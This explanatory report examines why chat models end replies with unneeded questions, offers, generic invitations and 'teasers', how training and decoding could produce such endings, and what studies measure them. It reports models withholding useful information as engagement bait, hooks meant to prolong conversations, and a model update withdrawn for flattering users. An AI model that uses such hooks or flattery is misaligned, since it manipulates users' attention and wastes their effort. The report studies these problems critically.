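# Unnecessary closing questions and invitations in chat model replies: where they come from and how to measure them

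## What kinds of endings do chat models use, and how are the models trained?

A chat model is a computer program that writes replies to a user's messages. The best-known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its replies often continue past the content the user asked for, and any sentences after that content are the reply ending. In many conversations, the ending contains a question, offer or invitation that the user has no use for. Users were already complaining about this in March 2023, when ytu8 (2023) posted *Could you make ChatGPT stop asking the user to ask questions?* on OpenAI's developer forum.

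Suppose a user types "Write a packing list for three days in Oslo", and the model lists a rain jacket, walking shoes, a warm layer, and a plug adapter. The reply could stop there or continue in any of these five ways.

| Kind of ending | Example under the Oslo list | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Is the trip in winter or summer?" | The model could use the answer to do the current task better |
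| Conversational question | "What are you most looking forward to?" | It invites the user to say more about themselves or the subject, and no task depends on the answer |
| Offer | "Would you like a second list for the children?" | It proposes one specific further thing, if the user agrees |
| Generic invitation | "Let me know if you need anything else." | It would fit almost any conversation |
| Teaser | "There is one item most visitors forget." | It hints at useful information and withholds it until the user asks |

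The question about the season affects what belongs on the list. A traveler needs insulated boots in Oslo in January but not in July, so the model must have assumed a season or included items for both, and the answer would let it correct the list. No answer to "What are you most looking forward to?" would change the list. The offer of a children's list could save a parent some typing, though the request doesn't mention children.

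Unlike the other endings, the teaser makes the answer itself worse. An item that most visitors forget belongs on a packing list. Naming it would have taken fewer words than hinting at it, and the user now has to send another message to get the complete list.

A reply can include the information that a teaser would only hint at. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on needs that users imply but do not state. In one example, a user who has finished preparing an event installation signs off, mentioning that the hatchback still needs loading. One reply wishes the user a safe drive. Another advises packing the car in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. The second reply uses a detail the user mentioned and gives the advice immediately, without a question or an offer. When a user has signalled that the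 task is complete, the benchmark gives credit only for something useful that connects to an earlier detail of the conversation, and a generic offer always fails.

### Why the question mark does not settle it

An offer can be phrased as a question or a statement. "Would you like a second list for the children?" and "If you want, I can write a second list for the children" propose the same thing, and the user can answer "yes" to either. Searching for question marks is easy but misses the second form. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes both forms: sometimes ChatGPT asked whether to put the information in a table, and sometimes it told the user to let it know if they wanted a version focused on certain themes. The latter starts like a generic invitation, but it is an offer because it names a specific piece of work.

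*NC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational competence, likewise labels both "I can help you with that" and "would you like me to look up the business hours?" as HelpOffer. The label is broader than the offer in the table above because it also covers general openers such as "how can I help you?". Separating specific offers from general ones is useful for studying unneeded endings, because users can judge only the specific ones, such as a proposal for a children's list, on their merits.

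Some closing questions are not requests for information. In the forum post *New tendency of ending all messages with “Just say”*, a user of GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, reported endings with a question about whether the user would like to continue, followed by the reply to type, "Yes, I'd like to continue". That reply gives permission at most, which the user could have given by making the next request.

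Replies can also request information without a question mark. In its launch post for GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model from March 2026, OpenAI printed a sample reply about how far an arrow flies. After giving the formula and a realistic range, the reply proposes a longer-distance scenario and says "Tell me:", followed by three bullet points for the distance, the type of bow, and whether the scenario is realistic or fictional. Only the third has a question mark. The last line offers to build a detailed trajectory model. The bullets are clarifying questions if that model is part of what the user wanted. If the user only wanted the range, the task is already complete, and the bullets request details for optional further work. The wording is the same either way, so whoever classifies the ending has to check the user's request.

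Teasers can be statements, questions or offers. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces a reply about a haircut, the wolf cut, that ended with a statement mentioning "one very specific mistake" that stylists make with it. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* collects other examples, including a question about whether the user wants to know the one thing doctors never think to check, and an offer to show three cars better suited to the user's needs, one of them undervalued. The car ending is both an offer and a teaser because it proposes a specific next step but withholds the cars' names, which are the useful part.

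In its *Model Release Notes* for 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduces "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". But many ordinary offers also begin with "If you want", so phrasing alone doesn't distinguish them from teasers. The difference is whether the user can tell, before replying, what they would get.

Some endings are hard to classify under any test. *ChatGPT's Communication Patterns Have Become Problematic*, another forum post, quotes a closing question about whether the model should treat certain moments differently if they ever happened again. Under the table's definition, this is not a clarifying question, because the answer does not help with the current task. It still resembles one, because the answer might affect later replies.

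### What makes an ending a ritual

A ritual ending is a closing question, offer or invitation that meets two conditions. The user would lose nothing if the reply ended without it, and the model produces such endings about as often when the conversation gives no reason for one as when it does. A teaser can also be a ritual ending, because it invites the user to ask, even if only implicitly.

The question about the season can have either property without the other.

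Suppose a user writes "Write a packing list for three days in Oslo, 10 to 12 January", and the model asks whether the trip is in winter or summer. The question is unnecessary because the dates already answer it. But if the same model nearly always reads dates correctly and asks about the season only when they are missing, the question is a single mistake, not a habit.

Suppose a model ends every packing list by asking when the trip is, even if the user has already named the month. The question is a habit because it recurs regardless of context. But it is still needed in reply to the original request, which gave no date, because the user can answer "winter" and get a better list.

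The second model's reply has both properties only when it asks the January traveller about the season. A generic invitation can have both more easily, because its wording does not depend on what the user said. In *Model keeps asking “Is there anything else I can help you with?”*, a post on a Google forum, Hernando reported that a model added this question to almost every reply in both vision and voice modes.

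A single reply can therefore show that an ending was unneeded, but not that it was habitual. Testing for a habit requires varying the conversation and seeing whether the ending stays. One user quoted by elDiarioAR did a rough version of this by editing and re-sending a message that had produced a promise of one special trick. Each time, the reply named a different trick. This is one person's account, and chat models normally pick their words with some randomness, so different answers alone are not surprising. Still, the result would fit a model that has learned the form of the hook and fills in the content only when the user asks. Another user in the same article noticed that in long conversations the hooks returned to things already discussed.

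Whether an ending is needed depends on the user as well as the task. *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a forum post, objects to closing questions but mentions less experienced users, who might not know how to respond without a prompt. In a spoken conversation, a closing phrase may also signal to the listener that the reply is over. Even a question relevant to the task takes the user time and effort to answer, so whether it is worth asking depends on its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting.

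### Where a habit can enter

Developers train a chat model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. A habit can enter during pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, or training on preferences or user signals, all of which change the model's weights, the numbers that determine which words come out. A habit can also come from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. The system prompt changes only the text the model works from.

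During pretraining, a model processes an enormous quantity of text. At each point in a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, lists publicly available information from the internet among the training data. Such text includes business letters that sign off with "let me know if you have any questions", customer-service pages, and headlines that leave out the point of the article. A model can therefore learn the patterns behind all five endings before anyone trains it to hold a conversation. At this stage, the model simply continues documents. Given the Oslo request, it might write a packing list, or it might write ten more requests, as if the first had come from a page of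 writing exercises.

Supervised fine-tuning uses a much smaller collection of example conversations, with replies written by people or other models. The model again learns to predict word by word, now on the example replies, and it starts to answer the Oslo request with a list. The basic procedure treats the closing line like the rest of the reply, as more words to predict. If 60 in every 100 example lists ended with an offer (an invented figure), a model that matches its examples well would end roughly 60 in 100 of its own lists with one. If nothing in the requests distinguishes those 60 from the other 40, the model has no basis for learning when an offer is appropriate, and users will get offers more or less at random. A shared idea of politeness among the writers could produce this pattern even if they followed no rule about endings.

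In preference training, a person or another model compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers commonly use many of these comparisons, called preference data, to train a reward model that can score any reply. The chat model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

The judge marks the reply as a whole. If a list with an offer beats a list without one, the judge may have preferred the offer or may have preferred that list because it was fuller, and the reward model can learn to score offers higher in either case. This stage can also make a habit more common than it was in the examples. If offers raise the score slightly but consistently, repeated training can push the invented 60 in 100 towards 100, while a consistent drop in score would push it down.

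Developers can base the scores on user behavior as well as judges' assessments. They might count thumbs-up clicks, further messages in the conversation, or visits the next day. These signals can conflict for the same ending. A teaser that prompts the user to write "which item?" raises the message count, but it may also annoy the user enough to click thumbs-down.

The system prompt is applied when the model is used, and the user normally does not see it. A developer can use it to make the model suggest a next step or stop when the answer is complete. The developer can change it in an afternoon without retraining the model, and the effect ends when the instruction is removed. A system prompt can also affect much more than endings. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in a release note titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update".

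Developers can also give such instructions through a setting. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) described one named "interactive", which OpenAI was building support for. By default the setting was on, and the model was supposed to write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. When it was off, the model was supposed to output only the requested content.

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) outlines how the company intends its models to behave. Its guidance affects replies only if it reaches the model through training or through instructions in the conversation. In training, for instance, people may write example replies that follow the guidance or use it to judge pairs of replies. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a revision of 29 October 2026 retired most of the document's detailed style guidance.

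Training can also produce habits that nobody intended. Willison (2024) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who wrote that training these models "can be more discovery than invention" and that the company often does not know exactly what the result will be. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered its users too much (Fortune, 2025).

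## How often do chat models end replies this way?

Published figures range from about 4% to 100% of replies. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted and which conversations they used. None of the figures below measures the share of ordinary replies that end with a question, offer or invitation the user had no use for.

### Offers in shopping answers

The lowest figure, 4.31% of answers, is for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. It comes from *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a preprint dated 21 November, which searched the model's answers to 383 purchase-oriented prompts for a list of phrases, including "if you'd like" and "I can help". An answer counts as having a "soft follow-up" if one of the phrases occurs anywhere in it, not only at the end.

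GPT-5.4 produced 1,050 answers to the 383 prompts because some prompts ran more than once. Tannenbaum calculated the share of each prompt's answers that contained a phrase, then averaged those shares so that every prompt counted equally. The result is the same as if 16 or 17 of the 383 prompts always produced a match and the rest never did. With this many prompts, the standard error is about one percentage point at most, so the choice of phrases affects the result much more than chance does.

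The eight sample replies in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.3 Instant show how much a count depends on the phrases searched for. Four replies come from that model and four from its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. Six of the eight end by offering something further or asking the user for details, and five of those endings contain "If you want". A search for "if you'd like" and "I can help" would miss four of the six, because neither phrase appears in any of the endings. It would flag the other two, both about archery, only because the model says "I can help" near the top when agreeing to the request.

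Tannenbaum's full list may include "If you want", and the list is not exhaustive, according to the preprint. The six-in-eight count is no better as an estimate of how often replies end this way, because OpenAI chose the samples to advertise other improvements. Even if OpenAI had chosen them at random, six out of eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

The shopping prompts are also a narrow sample, with none about essays, homework or personal problems. Aiso, the company behind the study, selected or generated them for its work monitoring how AI models answer questions relevant to its customers' brands. Of the 383 prompts, 221 are requests for a recommendation, 120 are questions about prices or comparisons, and 42 mention a transaction such as buying or booking.

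Even within this set, the wording of the prompt changes the reply. GPT-5.4 uses phrases that push a transaction, such as "book a demo", in 9.52% of its answers to prompts that mention a transaction and in none of its answers to prompts that ask for a recommendation. Tannenbaum does not give the same breakdown for soft follow-ups, but if one kind of closing language varies this much between two kinds of shopping prompt, the 4.31% probably doesn't apply to a conversation about a breakup.

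Aiso has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, and a low count supports the preprint's argument that general-purpose assistants do not act as salespeople. Tannenbaum also does not state whether the monitored answers came from the ChatGPT app or from the API, which developers use to send messages to a model from their own software.

### Questions in public chat collections

Collections of real conversations cover a wider range of requests. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions in four public collections. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come from research websites that passed users' messages to chat models. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. In OASST1, people wrote the assistant's replies.

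A program first extracted sentences with a question mark or a question form such as "would you". GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read each question in context and labelled its purpose. Borah and colleagues class questions as curious if they invite the user to explain, reflect or consider alternatives. These make up 17–28% of all questions across the four collections. The label closest to a ritual ending is "engagement maintenance", which covers generic prompts to continue, such as "Would you like me to continue?". It is one of the largest groups of non-curious questions in WildChat. In 92% of the cases they checked, human annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini on whether a question was curious.

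These figures are shares of questions, which can be very different from shares of replies. In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 replies contain 100 questions and 30 of those are generic prompts to continue, the prompts make up 30% of the questions but appear in at most 3% of the replies.

The counts can also miss offers phrased as statements, and they include questions anywhere in a reply, not just in the last line.

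Borah and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude models asked a larger share of curious questions than some small open models, such as Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 and Claude didn't necessarily use fewer ritual endings, because the questions not counted as curious include requests for missing information, which a user may well need to answer. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Borah and colleagues caution that newer ones may behave differently.

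### Claude, Gemini and the GPT models

Tannenbaum collected answers from Google's Gemini to the same shopping prompts, but counted soft follow-ups only for GPT-5.4. Other studies compare models from different developers, though they measure related behavior rather than closing lines.

*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) counts the questions in each reply to people facing high-stakes decisions. GPT-4o asked at least one question in 57.7% of its replies. At the other extreme, deepseek-chat asked six or more in 61.0%. Many of these were probably clarifying questions, since people describing such decisions usually leave out important facts.

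*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies models working as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. It reports how many of 100 sessions per model included a request for clarification. These requests came partway through, typically around the middle.

The 100% figure comes from *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts turns down suggestions to seek outside help. Excluding the three chatbots that repeated those suggestions longest, each chatbot offered to continue the conversation in 82.5% to 100% of its replies after a refusal. A user in that situation may need such an offer, so the figure is little evidence of how often chatbots add unnecessary ones when answering everyday requests, such as for a packing list. The chatbots also differed greatly in how often they asked about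 the user's safety after the user had changed the subject.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses simulated users who hold back some relevant information, and it scores how much of that information the assistant obtains.

| What was measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice replies with at least one question (*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*) | GPT-4o: 57.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 69.3% | – |
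| Agent sessions with a request for clarification (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*) | GPT-5.2: 52% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 23% | Gemini 3 Flash: 0% |
| Replies asking about safety after a change of subject (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*) | GPT-5.6 Luna: 90.7% | – | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.7% |
| Score for facts obtained from the user (*PersonaChatBench*) | GPT-6 Sol: 36.99 | Claude Opus 5.5: 65.60 | Gemini 3.8: 51.81 |

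The order of the developers changes from row to row. Claude is ahead of the GPT model on advice and on facts obtained, but behind it in agent sessions. The rows also use different generations of models, so the table can't be used to rank the three companies by how often their models ask questions, let alone how often they ask unnecessary ones.

Asking more questions can also be an improvement. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores whether models ask for clarification when a request calls for it. The average across all models was 24.2%, and twelve of the older ones scored below 10%. Three of the newest at the time, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. A user who noticed more questions in 2025 than in 2023 may therefore have been seeing more useful questions as well as more unnecessary ones.

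*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for nine behaviors. One of them, the "engagement hook", is closer to a ritual ending and covers any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. The study tested 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026.

The study's rates still don't describe ordinary conversations. It started from millions of WildChat messages, kept those where a model's reply had shown one of the nine behaviors, and added rewritten messages that made such replies more likely. It tested a new model for hooks only on messages where at least one of three older models had produced one. Across all 26 models, the three most common behaviors were failing to disclose being an AI, offering to replace human relationships, and flattery, which ranked third at 54%. Hooks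 therefore appeared at most 54% of the time, even on messages chosen because they had drawn hooks before. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6% of all checks and xAI's Grok-4.7 failed 13.8%, but these totals combine hooks with the other eight behaviors.

### ChatGPT's endings from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, ytu8 complained that ChatGPT ended every response by inviting the user to ask questions. Later complaints are about different wording, such as "Want me to…" in TechRadar's article and "Just say" in the forum post about GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

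A change to GPT-4o may be one reason for more offers in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI's release notes announced that the company had made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", which might well lead it to propose next steps more often. But the note does not mention closing lines, and OpenAI withdrew the update over flattery four days later.

The "If you want" endings are older than GPT-5.3 Instant. In that model's launch post of 3 March 2026, OpenAI printed answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant to a question about the biggest baseball signing of the off-season, and both close with an offer that begins "If you want, I can also". GPT-5.2 Instant offers to discuss whether the signing helps or harms competitive balance, so the user knows what they would get. The GPT-5.3 Instant offer is closer to a teaser. It proposes to explain why the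 off-season felt quieter than expected and adds that this is "an interesting signal" about the league's next phase, without naming the signal.

The same change appears in the replies to a user who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply includes a request for the user's age range, the kind of relationship they want and what keeps going wrong. GPT-5.3 Instant's reply gives nine numbered explanations, then introduces its closing question with "If you want a sharper take", which suggests that something was held back. Two pairs of replies are too few to show how common either style was. In its comments beside the samples, OpenAI discusses relevance and tone but not the endings.

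On 16 March, thirteen days after the launch, OpenAI announced the update that was meant to reduce teasers. Its examples of the unwanted phrasing include "I can tell you these three things that…", and it also promised a better "follow-up tone". The announcement doesn't say how common teasers were before or after the change. OpenAI had already written in August 2024 that measuring and communicating changes in model behavior in detail was still an area of research.

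OpenAI does not mention closing questions or invitations again in its release notes up to 18 August 2026. In May, it promised that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. That could also shorten endings, but OpenAI did not mention them.

For the newest models there is only indirect evidence. In *PersonaChatBench*, the score for facts obtained from the user fell from 61.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 36.99 for GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol still met almost all the needs that users expressed. GPT-6 Sol may ask fewer questions, or it may ask just as many but learn less from them. Offers and teasers would hardly affect the score. None of the counts above covers GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI was listing for developers by 17 November 2026.

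### Why complaints and access routes complicate the count

A screenshot of a teaser proves that the model wrote one, but estimating how often it does so also requires counting the replies that nobody complained about. Suppose a service sends 100 million replies a day and 1% of them end in a teaser (invented figures). That is a million teasers a day, easily enough to fill a forum with complaints, and the forum might look much the same if the share were 50%. People who dislike the endings also have more reason to post than people who ignore them. ytu8's "every response" is based on one person's impression and a single screenshot.

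The number of complaints can also rise while the model stays the same. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically moved existing conversations to newer ones, including GPT-5.3 Instant. Some users therefore began seeing its endings mid-conversation, without having chosen a new model. More complaints that week could simply mean that more people were using GPT-5.3 Instant.

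Counts from the app and the API can differ even when the model has the same name. In the app, OpenAI writes the system prompt and users can choose a style in their settings, while API developers write their own instructions. Small additions can have a large effect. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, but almost any addition to the request lowered its score, including an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Other models were less sensitive, so no single correction would convert API figures into app figures.

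The same model name can also refer to different models. In March 2025, OpenAI put an improved GPT-4o into ChatGPT and into one API version, chatgpt-4o-latest, and planned to add the changes to a dated API version some weeks later. Researchers who tested a dated version in the meantime would have measured the older behavior. Since 18 March 2026, ChatGPT has also switched paying users to GPT-5.4 mini once they reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so one account's replies from a single day can come from two models that behave differently.

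## Do models learn these endings from example conversations?

Models probably do learn closing lines from example conversations. They readily pick up style from supervised fine-tuning, and lines such as "Let me know if you need anything else" are common in the text people write. We don't know how much of the effect comes from the examples, because no one appears to have published a comparison of the same model trained on examples with and without closing lines.

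People used closing questions and invitations long before chat models existed. These lines are useful in conversations between people, which may be why they appear in example conversations.

### How people find out that a conversation is over

In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks (1973) used recordings of natural conversations, including telephone calls, to study how two people stop talking at the same point. Whenever one person finishes a turn, another may start, so the rules for taking turns never end a conversation alone. Going silent doesn't work either, because the other person may take it for anger or brusqueness.

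Saying goodbye solves part of the problem, because the second speaker's "bye" shows the first that they have understood and agree to stop. But a goodbye can come too early. People often hold back news until it fits something the other person has said, and the right moment may never arrive. So before the goodbyes, one of them says "We-ell" or "O.K." with a falling tone, taking a turn without adding anything. Schegloff and Sacks call this a possible pre-closing. The other person can then bring up whatever is left, or answer "O.K." and let the closing begin. In one 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing comes on page 20.

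Asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?" also checks whether the other person has more to discuss, but it invites more talk more strongly than a bare "O.K." does. It directly requests another topic, and a question calls for an answer in the next turn. Schegloff and Sacks argue that after a bare "O.K.", closing is the main possibility and more talk is the alternative.

Workers on Chorus, an experimental chat service launched in May 2016, made this check so often that it annoyed people. Users wrote to what looked like a single assistant on Google Hangouts, but several paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, proposed messages and voted on each other's proposals. A message normally went out once 40% of the workers present supported it. In the first month, 59 users held 320 sessions, averaging just under 11 minutes each.

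The workers had to judge when a session was over, and they often couldn't tell. Huang, Lasecki and colleagues (2016) report in *Is there anything else I can help you with?* that workers frequently asked users to confirm that they were done. Each worker had a different idea of what counted as the end, so a user could get the question several times. One user, who wanted to know what to eat after dental surgery, got it twice within a few messages and asked, "Why keep asking?" Another user said thanks after choosing a show to attend, and a worker asked whether they needed any food on the way out. In a third session, the user had already said no when the crowd offered a choice between typing EXIT to leave and typing CATS for cat jokes, and the user chose the jokes.

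Huang and colleagues attribute the repeated question to the workers' uncertainty, but the pay scheme may also have contributed. Workers earned points toward bonus pay for proposing messages, having them accepted and waiting, and they needed a minimum number of points before they could submit the job. Asking "Anything else?" again was an easy way to earn points. Huang and colleagues don't report how often workers asked the question, and they didn't vary the pay, so their study can't separate the two explanations.

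The phrase has much less purpose in a text-based chat with a model. The model has no shift to finish and no other customer waiting, and the user can close the window without seeming rude, then return a week later with another request. People who write example replies for models may well carry the phrase over from customer service, where it did have a purpose, but neither study examined any model's training data.

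### Stop, or start another sentence

Suppose the model has just written the last item on the Oslo packing list, the plug adapter. The next token is either an end marker, at which the program stops and shows the reply, or the start of more text. The model assigns the end marker a probability in the same way as any word, and nothing in the basic procedure makes it check first whether the user needs anything else.

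Supervised fine-tuning sets that probability by means of a loss, a number that is high when the model found the example reply improbable. For a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, following a conversation x, the loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the example, and yₙ is the end marker. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

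Now take all the example lists that give the model no clue about whether a closing line will follow, and suppose that 55% of them have one. If the model gives probability p to going on, its average loss at this point is

−0.55 log p − 0.45 log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest when p is exactly 0.55. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 there, compared with 1.09 for a model that goes on with probability 0.9. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model to match how often the habit appears in its examples. The loss for a closing question depends only on the text before it, so it is the same whether the user in the example answered the question, ignored it or complained about it.

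The exaggeration can come later, when a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the likelier ones. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them:

0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.3025 / 0.505 ≈ 0.60

Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the model adds a closing line every time.

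| Learned probability of a closing line | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |

A slight majority in the examples can thus become a fixed habit, and a slight minority can disappear.

This calculation treats "start a closing line" as one token, which is only sometimes right. Suppose the 0.55 is split into 0.25 for "Let", 0.20 for "If" and 0.10 for "Would", against 0.45 for the end marker. The end marker is then the most probable single token, so greedy decoding always ends the reply there. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a closing line falls to about 0.36. But if every closing line in the examples starts a new paragraph, they all begin with the same line break, which gets the whole 0.55 and is more probable than the end marker. Whether a low temperature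 makes closing lines more or less common can therefore depend on how the examples are laid out.

### What fine-tuning changes in a reply

The most direct measurements of learned style date from 2023 and 2024. The models tested are long out of date, but the results can still indicate what kinds of things a model learns from example conversations.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions trained further as assistants. The assistant version of Meta's Llama-2-7b answered 1,000 requests. At each position in its answers, Lin and colleagues gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the assistant had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%.

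The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Results were similar for two models that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so example replies alone can produce this kind of shift. Lin and colleagues also write that the assistant versions often produced tokens encouraging the user to ask more, but they don't give a figure.

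They found that the base model and the assistant version differed less later in a reply. The extra training could still be largely responsible for closing lines, even though they come last, because this finding is an average over many tokens. The token that matters most here is the one where the model either stops or goes on. Once a reply has begun "Let me know if you", almost any language model can predict the next few words, and those easy tokens far outnumber that single choice. The base model was also continuing an answer that the assistant version had begun, and a polite, well-organized answer might lead even a base model to predict a polite ending.

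In the second half of the study, Lin and colleagues left the base models' weights unchanged and put a short instruction and three example exchanges before each request. Each example answer ends with a stock closing. One is a hope that the answer helps, one is the question "Is there anything else you would like to know?", and one is an invitation to get in touch with any other questions.

The base models then produced similar endings. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7b gave the new name and ended with the question from the second example, word for word. Llama-2-70b ended a list of murder-mystery twists with an offer of further assistance, and Llama-2-7b ended a Bloody Mary recipe by telling the user not to hesitate to ask. The examples seem to have prompted the model to add a closing, but the phrase "don't hesitate" appears in none of the three, so it must have learned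 that wording in pretraining.

Mistral's own fine-tuned assistant also answered the Facebook question. It got the answer wrong and ended without a closing line, whereas the base model given three examples had added a stock one. This is only one question, but the difference is what one would expect if the ending depends on which examples a model has seen.

Still, the evidence is thin. Lin and colleagues picked these replies to illustrate other points, and two later replies in the Bloody Mary conversation don't end with an invitation. They used greedy decoding, so a closing line could appear every time even if the model gave it only a slightly higher probability than stopping. The instruction before the examples also asked for "an engaging tone", and they didn't report what happens when the three closing sentences are missing. GPT-4 graded the replies and gave the Facebook answer full marks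 for engagement, partly because its tone invited further questions. This hints that judges may also favor such endings.

### Copying another assistant

A developer who trains a new model on the replies of an existing assistant may pass on that assistant's manners as well.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of several sizes to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of examples, including about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. They then compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's.

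| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second reply from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's reply does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's reply does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column is a rough upper limit, because ChatGPT doesn't always repeat its own format. The copies nearly reached that limit on lists and tone.

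The copies got worse at answering factual questions. After training on the broad collection, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 15% correctly, down from 20%, while ChatGPT answered 31% correctly. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the best copy's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Gudibande and colleagues did not measure closing questions or invitations. The closest feature they counted was the summary paragraph, which also tends to come at the end of a reply and can usually be left out. Most of its rise, 38 of 46 percentage points, came within the first 20 million tokens. If closing lines behave like summary paragraphs, a model needs relatively few examples to learn them. But a summary depends on the answer above it and a generic invitation doesn't, so the two may not be equally easy to copy.

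It is also unclear how many closing lines the ChatGPT examples contained. ytu8 complained in March 2023, two months before this study, that every response ended with an invitation. If the collected conversations were similar, the models trained on them had many invitations to learn from.

Imitation could also make a habit stronger from one model to the next. Suppose one model adds a closing line with probability 0.55, and its developers generate training examples from it at temperature 0.5. About 60% of those examples will have a closing line. A second model that matches them and generates at the same temperature will add a closing line to 69% of its replies, and a third model trained on those replies in the same way will add one to 83%. This can happen even if no one prefers the endings, but it requires that the closing lines share a first token, that the temperature is below 1 and that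 nobody removes the lines along the way. The studies here don't test whether this has happened between real assistants.

### Is the habit older than fine-tuning?

Some repetition in models' writing starts in pretraining. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, studied repeated sequences of parts of speech, which they call templates. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share almost no words, but both follow the order article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

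The study used OLMo-7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data. Shaib and colleagues took a random sample of 10 billion tokens from the pretraining text and listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six parts of speech. About 75% of the templates in the model's output were on that list, compared with 34% of other sequences from its output. They also tested versions of the model saved during pretraining. The first, saved after 4 billion tokens, was already much better at predicting text that fit the templates than other text. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model learned the templates early in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning.

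This does not fully settle the question for closing lines. A base model may well have learned "Let me know if you have any questions" from pretraining and still rarely add it to a packing list. The study did not examine where in a reply templates occur, and its main tasks were summaries and open-ended text, which rarely call for a closing offer.

The paper also found that when OLMo summarized movie reviews, 97.0% of its summaries contained a template under greedy decoding, and between 95.8% and 97.8% did under the other settings tried. The model already gave the templates such high probability that some randomness made little difference, so decoding evidently didn't cause the habit. The same may be true of closing lines in some models. If a model has learned to produce a closing line with probability 0.97, the habit came from the example conversations or a later stage of training, and the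 temperature setting adds almost nothing to it.

### Tracing a closing line to its source

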